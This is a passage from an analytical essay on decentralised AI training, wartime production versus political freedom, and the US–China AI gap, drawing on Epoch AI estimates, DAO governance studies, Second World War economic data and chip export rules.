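Prime Intellect also went back to a central cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3 project. Training over the internet is harder than training in one place, so a developer who can get a cluster has little reason to train over the internet unless the project is meant to have no owner.

### Could they catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training grew about fivefold. In December 2025 the frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year (20 ÷ 5), and the time needed to close it would be

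ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, so decentralised runs would catch up around 2031.

But at 20-fold a year, decentralised runs would grow more than three million-fold in five years. Plenty of AI chips exist outside the largest data centres, each of which holds less than 2 per cent of the total, and many may sit idle for long periods, though Epoch AI thinks decentralised groups could use only a fraction of them. To estimate that fraction, it looked at earlier networks of scattered computers. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for a GPT-4-generation model. Bitcoin, which pays people to run specialised computers, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would buy an AI data centre of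 about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow between 50 and 5,000 times. It thinks the fast growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold expansion would take less than three. After that, decentralised runs could grow only as fast as people bought better chips or more people joined.

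Growth may already have fallen below the trend. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs of 2025 at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. Continued 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, but no run in the table is close to that size.

The frontier may be nearer than Epoch AI assumed, however. It took Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its example of a frontier model and estimated that it used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶. Covenant-72B used about a 210th of that, and

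ln 210 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.9 years.

That brings the date forward by about a year, to early 2030, if decentralised growth returns to its old rate. But Kaplan credits most recent progress to better algorithms, many of which laboratories keep secret, so decentralised groups could match the laboratories' compute and still build less capable models.

Decentralised groups can matter without matching the frontier. Clark, in *Import AI 439*, calls decentralised training "a political technology" because it would let universities, governments and independent groups pool their compute, while about five companies determine the frontier. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) makes a similar argument, noting that only the largest technology firms can afford to train large models from scratch. A consortium of twenty universities looks like a more plausible user of these methods than a million people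 with gaming computers, because Covenant-72B needed only about twenty well-equipped participants at a time.

### Models that companies give away

Most people who run AI on their own machines use open-weight models, which companies usually train in ordinary data centres. So a single company still decides what to train and whether to release it.

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six months if an open model must score strictly higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. On Epoch AI's index of ability, the gap averaged eight points, similar to the gap between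 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those out.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5. But Alibaba, which has published many open models, offered Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026 only through its own servers. Keeping models closed makes commercial sense because a company that publishes its weights pays for the training, and then any competitor with enough chips can sell access to the model. This competition is harder for Chinese firms to bear because price wars have already thinned their profits.

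Fair Observer writes that roughly 80 per cent of American AI start-ups build on Chinese open models. The figure seems to come from an investor's remark about only the start-ups that use open models, a much smaller group. Even so, many developers would be affected if the Chinese releases stopped.

Decentralised groups could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year. They could switch to an American open model, but in May 2026 that would have meant a weaker one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, against 152 for Kimi K2.6. Or they could rent a closed model, but they might lose access to it, as users of Anthropic's two best models did in June.

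Decentralised groups would also be worse off if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, because they often start from one. INTELLECT-2, for example, used 800 nodes to improve one of Alibaba's models. Without these releases, a group would have to train its own starting model, which would probably be about as good as Covenant-72B. Moonshot used about twelve times as much compute for Kimi K2.5, which it released two months before Covenant-72B appeared.

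### Who ends up in charge

Groups that reject owners still have to make decisions, such as what to train next and how to spend money. Many blockchain projects use a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which puts its rules into software and lets members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. Each token usually carries one vote.

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on how DAOs work. DAOs can raise money across borders very quickly. Thousands of people gave ConstitutionDAO more than $40 million in a few days to bid for an early copy of the US Constitution, and the software refunded them when the bid failed. All of a DAO's votes and payments are public, and a hostile government finds a DAO difficult to shut down.

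Control nevertheless tends to concentrate. In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes cast on a proposal together controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional companies. Another study found that turnout had fallen over time to 1 or 2 per cent. In 7.54 per cent of 872 DAOs, the insiders who built or ran the project had enough votes on average to decide matters alone. Anyone with enough money can also buy control. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy accumulated tokens in Compound, a lending service, and won a vote to move part of its reserves into a vault the trader controlled.

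Most of the DAOs in these studies run financial services, so the figures may not carry over exactly to AI. Concentration could be worse in AI, because few members of a training project understand the technical choices well enough to challenge the engineers. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could vote on members' behalf, which would raise turnout, but they warn that members would have little control over what the agents did.

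Bittensor is an example from AI itself. In April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left the network, where it had trained the model. In a published statement, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three people who approve changes to the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). He also accused Steeves of stopping Covenant AI's payments, restricting its ability to moderate its own channels and selling tokens to put pressure on it.

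Steeves denied most of this. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to stop payments and had sold less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting critical posts, and did not respond to the charge that he controlled the three approvers. Outsiders cannot easily settle who was right, but TAO, the token in which contributors to every Bittensor project are paid, lost 15 per cent of its value in two hours.

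Dare's departure also shows an advantage of the arrangement. Covenant AI could leave without asking permission and had already published its model under a licence that lets anyone use it, whereas an engineer who resigns from Anthropic cannot take Claude. But leaving split the group that had built the largest decentralised model. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* reports that Steeves started a replacement project, Teutonic, and promised a model with a trillion parameters. Its contributors compete rather than cooperate, since whoever holds the best model gets all the rewards until somebody beats it. Teutonic has released a model with 10 billion parameters, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

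### A project with nobody to regulate

A fully decentralised project would have no office to receive a letter like the one that took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Decentralised training limits the reach of these rules, because a group could train a moderately sized model without a large site.

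Decentralised groups appeal to people who live under an authoritarian government mainly because no company is in charge of them. Activists have used DAOs to raise money for Ukraine and to experiment with mutual aid in Iran and Hong Kong. The lack of a company would also protect a group that trained a model to help design weapons, since no company would test the model before release or be held responsible for the damage.

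Today's projects are easier to stop than their supporters imply. The US government could order Pluralis to switch off its Authorizer. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through a storage service run by Cloudflare, an American company. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a single validator, normally the one with the most tokens staked, kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers needed. A government could also identify and locate the three people who approve changes to Bittensor.

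Developers could remove these weak points, but some of them protect the project. The Authorizer checks that each machine runs unaltered software, because a hostile contributor could otherwise corrupt the model. Without a gatekeeper, a government would find it harder to shut a project down but easier to join and sabotage it.

A decentralised model could be dangerous even if it is years behind the frontier, because the risk depends on what it can do. Better algorithms keep increasing what developers can get from a given amount of compute, so a rule that covers only very large training runs could miss a dangerous model even if decentralised groups never gathered more chips than they have now. Governments may see little need to act while decentralised models trail the frontier by years.

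## Whether freedom or production decided the contests of the twentieth century

Free and authoritarian states fought or armed against each other for most of the twentieth century, which gives them a much longer record than AI companies or decentralised groups have. Most of the free countries were on the winning side in both world wars and the Cold War, and that side was also the richer one each time. These three victories therefore fit both the view that freedom decides such contests and the view that production does. The useful evidence comes from cases where the freer side did not produce more.

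### Were Germany and Japan simply too small?

Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, thinks the democracies owed much of their success to luck. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007), he argues that the Soviet Union lost because its planned economy could not cope with the later stages of development, while Germany and Japan, which had efficient capitalist economies, lost because they were medium-sized countries fighting a much larger coalition.

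Gat rejects explanations that credit democracy itself. Shared liberalism did not make Britain and France allies, since they came close to war at the end of the nineteenth century, when Britain was seeking an alliance with Germany. He also doubts that a better cause made people in democracies fight harder, given that fascism was new and exciting in the 1930s and democracy looked old and dispirited.

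In Gat's view, the democracies won because of the United States, which throughout the century was more powerful than the next two strongest states combined. Its freedoms helped it to grow, partly by attracting immigrants. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similar liberal institutions and never became great powers, because they lacked as much habitable land. Gat concludes that without the United States, the liberal democracies might well have lost the century's great struggles.

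One objection is that a country is too small only in relation to the enemies it fights. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 with an economy less than a fifth as large. Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June and declared war on the United States in December, while still at war with Britain. If dictators are more likely than elected leaders to take such gambles, Germany and Japan lost partly because of how their rulers made decisions. Some political scientists think democracies tend to win their wars because elected leaders avoid such gambles.

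### What the war economies produced

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, limits how much a country can spend on war. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the great powers' GDP for each year of the Second World War, with a ratio of 2.0 meaning the first side produced twice as much as the second.

| Year | Allies to Axis | Soviet Union to Germany |
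|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The Allied figures include the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, although neither was at war with Germany until 1941. In 1938 Britain and France alone, excluding their empires, produced only about 70 per cent as much as Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan.

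The same figures allow a rough test of Gat's claim about the United States. Without American output, the Allies' 1942 advantage of 2.1 to 1 becomes a disadvantage of 0.7 to 1. Without Soviet output, the advantage falls only to 1.8 to 1. But GDP understates the Soviet contribution. According to Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, about 85 per cent of the German army was on the eastern front for most of the war, and about 75 per cent of German casualties occurred there.

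Production also took time to matter. Until early 1942 Germany and Japan won one campaign after another against richer opponents, because their forces were better organised and more skilful. Harrison thinks economics began to decide the war only after Germany and Japan failed to win the quick victory they had planned. The Allies could then replace their losses and survive their mistakes, which the Axis could not. If a race to AGI ended as quickly as the Axis leaders hoped their war would, total output might matter less than it did in 1944.

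Factories turned the Allies' larger GDP into an even larger advantage in weapons. These are Harrison's figures for output from 1942 to 1944, in thousands:

| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.0 | 153.1 |
| Britain | 20.7 | 61.6 |
| Soviet Union | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Germany | 35.2 | 65.0 |
| Italy | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 40.7 |
| **Allies to Axis** | **4.7 to 1** | **2.6 to 1** |

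### The Soviet exception

Soviet arms production in 1942 counts against the view that freedom makes a country productive in war. The Soviet Union was one of the most totalitarian states in history. By then it had lost territory where more than 60 million of its people had lived before the war, and its GDP was about 70% of Germany's. Yet it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600.

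The Soviet Union was also an exception to the rule that rich countries produce most in war. In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) pooled twenty national cases from the two world wars and found that GDP per head before the war explained three-fifths of the variation in how output changed during it. Poor countries tended to collapse under attack, because peasants stopped selling food to cities that had nothing to offer them in return. This happened to Russia in the First World War and to China after Japan invaded in 1937. Soviet income per head in 1938 was about 40 per cent of Germany's, so the precedents suggested that the Soviet Union would collapse too.

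Several things prevented this. The state could take grain from farmers, so they could not refuse to feed the towns. It raised the military share of national output from 17 per cent in 1940 to 61 per cent in 1942, a faster shift than any other great power managed. Factories mass-produced a small range of standard weapons, while German firms relied on skilled craftsmen and kept altering their designs. American and British aid also helped. Harrison lists leadership and national feeling alongside coercion, and notes that central administration was a shambles until the worst of the crisis had passed. Planning was therefore only part of the explanation.

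War deaths amounted to 18 or 19 per cent of the Soviet working population, and the country lost about a quarter of its physical wealth. In the United States both figures were 1 per cent or less.

The Soviet Union out-produced Germany, which was richer, but Germany was a dictatorship too, so we can infer little from the comparison about how either would have done against a democracy of the same size. The comparison with the United States is harder to interpret. In 1942 the American economy was about 4.5 times the size of the Soviet one, and it built only slightly more tanks over the next two years. But the United States was also building most of the Allies' aircraft and nearly all their warships, while spending a smaller share of its output on the war. Stalin's system was very good at concentrating a modest economy on a few known products, but it did not make that economy large.

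### Do democracies fight better, or choose easier wars?

Political scientists have also looked for an effect of democracy in the larger record of wars that includes countries other than the great powers. In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), Lake reported that democracies were more likely to defeat autocracies than to lose to them. He argued that rulers whom society cannot easily control take more of its wealth for themselves, which gives them a reason to expand and makes them prone to war.

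In *Democracies at War* (2002), Reiter and Stam calculate that democracies have won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that elected leaders usually start only wars they expect to win, because they fear that voters will punish them for a defeat, and that soldiers who grew up in societies that value the individual show more initiative in battle. They reject the idea that democracies win because they are richer, get more out of their economies, or have other democracies come to their rescue. If they are right, freedom helps a country in war directly, rather than by raising its production.

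Desch counted the wars again and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Using Lake's method and newer data, he found that democracies had won 23 of 28 wars. Using Reiter and Stam's method, which counts how often the more democratic side won, he found that it had won 36 of 51. He then removed the cases he thought could not test the theory. These included wars in which a dictatorship supplied most of the winning side's strength, as in Europe from 1941 to 1945, wars in which one side was more than twice as strong by at least two of three measures, and wars that mattered far more to one side than to the other. Only 21 cases remained, and the more democratic side had won 12 of them.

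If every war were a coin toss, the more democratic side would win at least 12 out of 21 about a third of the time, and at least 23 out of 28 only about once in 2,200 attempts. The record therefore looks much like chance once we remove the mismatches, though it looks impressive with them included.

The main dispute is whether to exclude mismatches, as Desch does. Reiter and Stam argue that elected leaders pick wars they can win. Such wars are often mismatches, so excluding them discards many of the cases in which the theory would show its effect. But a strong country can pick easy wars under any political system, and Desch calculates from Reiter and Stam's own model that democracy had one of the smallest effects of any factor on the chance of winning. Much of the evidence also comes from a few countries. Britain, Israel and the United States make up about 56 per cent of the cases involving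 the most democratic states and 75 per cent of those states' victories, and they might have won for reasons unrelated to democracy.

The Vietnam War is an obvious problem for the idea that elected leaders avoid wars they will not win. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies* (Downes 2009) questions the theory partly because of that war, and Reiter has replied to Downes's argument and to several of Desch's cases. One counterexample need not refute a theory about probabilities, but there have been so few great wars that each disputed case matters a good deal.

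Battles give far more data than wars. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004) analysed 223 twentieth-century battles. It measured success by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so a low number is good for the attacker. In the first calculation, attackers who were more democratic than their opponents did better, even after adjusting for troop numbers and equipment. But this calculation explained only 4 per cent of the variation between battles.

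Biddle and Long then added the two countries' levels of schooling, the number of recent coups as a sign of trouble between soldiers and politicians, and the majority religion as a rough measure of culture. The new calculation explained 42 per cent of the variation, and the effect of democracy reversed. Between two attackers with equal schooling, similar relations with their armies and the same culture, the more democratic one suffered more casualties for each one it inflicted. When they left culture out again, democracy had no statistically significant effect.

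The cultural measure is the least reliable part of this analysis. Its two most important categories are American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and Israeli battles against Arab forces between 1948 and 1982. Something about those countries clearly mattered, but religion may only be a proxy for it.

Holding schooling and civil-military relations constant, as the second calculation does, is also a problem if democracy leads a country to educate its people and keep its generals out of politics. The calculation then removes the main ways in which democracy helps, much as comparing only students who know the same amount would hide the benefit of studying. If schooling and stable politics make democracy possible instead, the second calculation is the right one. Biddle and Long do not settle which is true.

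Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argues that wealth explains why democracies have fought well. He examined hundreds of battles fought from 1898 to 1987 and found that the side with the more developed economy regularly fought better. This fits Harrison's finding about war economies and casts doubt on the claim that free soldiers fight better. The claim that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully holds up better, but it concerns whether a free country would start a conflict it could not win, not whether it would build the better weapon.

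### Rockets, bombs and chips

The Cold War is a better guide than the world wars to contests over advanced technology. It lasted more than forty years, the two sides never fought each other directly on a large scale, and both spent heavily on science.

The Soviet Union did very well on projects that a government could define in advance. It tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, using a close copy of an American design that its spies had supplied. In 1957 it launched the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the first satellite, and in 1961 it put the first person into space. The state could give each project its best engineers and whatever materials they needed, and could easily tell whether it had worked. Some state-directed projects still failed. All four launches of the N1, a giant rocket built to send people to the Moon, failed between 1969 and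 1972.

In computing, by contrast, the Soviet Union started well but fell behind. A team led by Sergei Lebedev in Kiev had a working electronic computer by 1951, and his later designs were respectable. But at the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, so that they could also run software written for the IBM machines. By the time the first Soviet versions reached users in the early 1970s, IBM had already brought out the System/360's successor.

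The historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes how Alexander Shokin, the minister in charge of Soviet electronics, ordered an engineer to make an exact copy of an American chip within three months. Copying had worked for the atomic bomb, because a bomb of an old design can still destroy a city. Chips kept improving, so even a perfect copy was soon out of date.

Suppose the number of components on the best chips doubles every two years and copying one takes six years. The copier's newest chip will always have an eighth as many components as the leader's (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), even if it copies perfectly. Working harder could shorten the lag but never eliminate it. Frey's theory predicts this gap for a follower that does not invent.

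Even copying chips was difficult, because Soviet engineers could not tell from a finished chip how its makers had purified the silicon or kept dust out of the factory. As a result, many of the chips Soviet plants produced did not work. American manufacturers had millions of civilian customers, whose orders paid for better factories and gave engineers practice. Soviet chipmakers depended mainly on the armed forces, which needed fewer chips.

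Western countries also restricted sales of advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, so Soviet institutions were not the only cause of the lag. The fault may also lie with central planning rather than dictatorship. South Korea and Taiwan laid the foundations of their chip industries under authoritarian governments, and Samsung was making memory chips by 1983, four years before South Korea's transition to democracy began. Both countries had private firms, sold to foreign customers and could buy American technology. Gat would call them capitalist dictatorships of the kind he thinks can succeed, although they were small and depended on American protection.

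Harrison's figures show that Soviet GDP per head made little overall gain on the American level. It was 35 per cent of that level in 1938, 36 per cent in 1973 and 33 per cent in 1987. Japan's was 38 per cent in 1938, fell to 20 per cent after the war and reached 77 per cent by 1987. Japan had become a democracy by then, but it had always had private firms, so its growth does not separate the effect of freedom from that of markets.

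### What happens when countries become democratic

Economists can study the effect of freedom in more cases, because many countries have become or stopped being democracies since 1960. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its GDP per head is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

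The main difficulty is that dictatorships often fall during an economic slump, so growth afterwards may be only a recovery that would have happened anyway. Acemoglu and his colleagues dealt with this by comparing countries that became democracies with others whose GDP had followed a similar path in the years before. They also used regional waves of democratisation, such as those in Latin America and eastern Europe, in which a country's neighbours can push it towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy. Both methods gave similar results.

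A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years is about 0.7 per cent a year. That is valuable, but small compared with the differences in economic size that mattered in the Second World War. If the Axis economies had each been a fifth larger in 1942, the Allies would still have produced about 1.7 times as much as the Axis. The estimate is also an average of mostly small and middle-sized countries, none of them competing to lead the world in technology.

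Gat gives another reason to doubt all evidence from this period. After 1945 the United States dominated the capitalist world, and capitalist countries had no successful authoritarian great power to imitate or turn to for help. Some democracies may have prospered because the United States, the richest country in the world, favoured them with trade, loans and protection. The wave method does not solve this problem, because American influence could have caused some of the waves. If China offered similar benefits to authoritarian governments, the gain from democracy might shrink.

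The evidence on innovation is more divided. Wang and colleagues (2021), in a study of 132 countries, found autocracies less innovative. Gao and colleagues (2017), using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) also found no link between democracy and innovation.

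Democracies as a group patent more than autocracies, as Gao and colleagues accept, but they are also richer on average and have older universities, and it is hard to adjust for every such difference. Gao and colleagues instead tested whether a country's patenting rose after it became a democracy, relative to countries whose system stayed the same. This removes fixed differences between countries, such as their geography and much of their culture, but it measures the effect only in countries that changed. The United States was a democracy throughout and China was never one, so neither provides evidence of what a change of system does. Many countries that did change had few research laboratories before or after, and becoming a democracy does not create a semiconductor industry within ten years.

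Patents are also a poor measure of innovation, because governments can inflate their number and firms often keep their best methods secret. An authoritarian state that rewards patent filing may look more inventive than it is, which would hide a real advantage of democracies.

The findings on growth and innovation can both be true. Acemoglu and his colleagues think democracy raises GDP through investment, schooling, economic reform, better public services and less unrest. A country can gain from all of these without inventing anything. If they are right, the 20 per cent rise in GDP is good evidence that freedom makes ordinary countries richer, but weak evidence for the claim that the free-society view of AI depends on, that freedom keeps a leading country at the frontier.

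### Three contests with the same winner

Three great-power contests are a very small sample, and they were not independent. The First World War helped cause the Second, which led to the Cold War. The United States was the largest economy and on the winning side each time. None of the three set a large authoritarian economy against a smaller group of democracies, so we can't tell from these outcomes alone whether freedom or size mattered more. Counting battles or countries gives hundreds of observations, but most involve states far too small to lead a technological race.

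History does rule out some strong claims. Freedom is not necessary for producing weapons on a vast scale, since Stalin's dictatorship out-produced a richer enemy. Production is also not enough for a regime to survive. Production and survival were closely connected in wartime, because defeat ended regimes of every kind, including the German Empire in 1918 and the French Third Republic in 1940. But the Soviet Union kept roughly level with the United States in nuclear weapons, lost no great war and still dissolved in 1991.

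The Soviet Union's economy had failed as well as its politics, so even this case does not isolate the effect of a lack of freedom. Isolating it would take an authoritarian state with private firms, foreign trade and an economy as large as the American one. Germany and Japan had private firms but smaller economies, while the Soviet Union had a large population but lacked private firms. China is the first to come close to meeting all three conditions, and its contest with the United States has not ended.

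## Whether America's lead comes from its institutions or its chips

China's AI models trail American ones. China's lack of political freedom could explain this, but so could the American ban on selling it the best chips. Published measures disagree on how far behind China is.

### Measuring the gap

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the gap "effectively closed", because the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

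Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had 1,464. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the chance that a user prefers Claude is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

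The 2.7 per cent gap means little because Arena's rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model's chance of beating another. Arena is also poor at separating models on everyday questions that both answer well. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to the site.

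Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability, each test's difficulty and how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

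These scores give a rough check on the trend. For some leading Chinese models, the table shows when American models passed the same score. The longer lag is measured from the last American record-holder that the Chinese model outscored, and the shorter one from the first that it did not outscore.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | American models passed this score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
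| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | September to December 2024 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | March to April 2025 | 3 to 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | March to April 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | June to August 2025 | 6 to 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | November to December 2025 | 5 to 6 |
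| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | February to March 2026 | 4 to 5 |

The lag grew in 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026, but it never disappeared. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3's score a 90 per cent range of 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model about three to seven months behind. Differences of a month or two between rows may therefore be noise.

The measured gap depends on the choice of tests, even for a single model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gave 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and multi-step agent tasks, which Kimi K3 was good at. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Kimi K3 still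 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

All of these lags are also measured between release dates, so they leave out models that laboratories have not yet released. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

### From July to November 2026

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

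In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months. It adds that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and included new tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that tracks how often a model makes up an answer. Part of the wider gap therefore comes from the new method, but Kimi K3 fell to ninth place before the change.

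Part of the swing comes from release timing. When a leader and a follower release models at different times of the year, the gap between them will look smallest just after the follower's release and largest just after the leader's, even if neither has gained on the other.

### What each explanation predicts

If America's lead comes from its free institutions, American developers should stay ahead of Chinese developers with equal chips, new methods should keep coming from free countries, and other free countries should also do well against China. If the lead comes from chips, it should grow when China loses access to them, and Chinese firms with more chips should do better than those with fewer.

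France weakens the institutional explanation, because it shows that free institutions are not enough to put a country ahead of China. Mistral, the leading French developer, released Mistral Medium 3.5 in late April 2026, and it scored 142.5 on Epoch AI's index. Models that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had released in the previous eight days scored 149.2 and 151.0. Mistral sells Medium 3.5 as a medium-sized model, but none of its other models in Epoch AI's data up to early August scored higher.

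The nearest thing to a comparison at equal compute comes from the summer of 2025. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B Thinking with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate, and it scored 144.8. Eleven days later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 140.7. OpenAI gave this model away and kept better ones to sell, so it may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could. Even so, the two results provide no evidence that a Chinese developer gets less ability out of the same compute.

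Comparisons between American companies, which share the same institutions, show that compute is not enough either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher.

### Could a shortage of chips explain the whole lag?

American firms control about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. A developer with less compute can still reach the leader's level later, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. If this requirement falls by a factor g each year, a developer with one r-th of the leader's compute will catch up with the leader's present level after

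ln r ÷ ln g years.

Estimates of g vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, and finds a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. With r = 7, the predicted lag is 13 months using the sixfold estimate and six to eight and a half months using MIRI's range. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months.

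On these figures, a shortage of chips is enough to explain the whole lag, and Chinese developers may even be doing better than their compute would predict. But the calculation is crude, because a country's total compute does not determine the size of its largest training run, and the estimate for Chinese firms may miss chips they rent abroad. MIRI's rate also includes whatever followers gain by copying, so it doesn't measure how well Chinese developers would do without copying.

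### Rented chips and the November rule

Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it barred exports to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but the rule left unclear whether renting computing power counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years. That was as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

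The United States then loosened its chip export controls. In 2025 it dropped a rule that would have restricted exports to most countries. In January 2026 a new rule in the Federal Register let companies apply to sell certain chips to China, up to half the number they had shipped to American customers.

The United States tightened its chip export controls again within months. In May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that they also needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries (BIS, 2026). Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier also needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

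The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations if they ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025 and about a 25th of its estimate for GPT-5. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model but not a new flagship.

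*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad. The company expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027.

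These reports support the chip explanation, but the rule can't have caused the gap that had already opened by mid-September. American releases and the new scoring method account for some of that gap, and stronger defences against copying may account for more.

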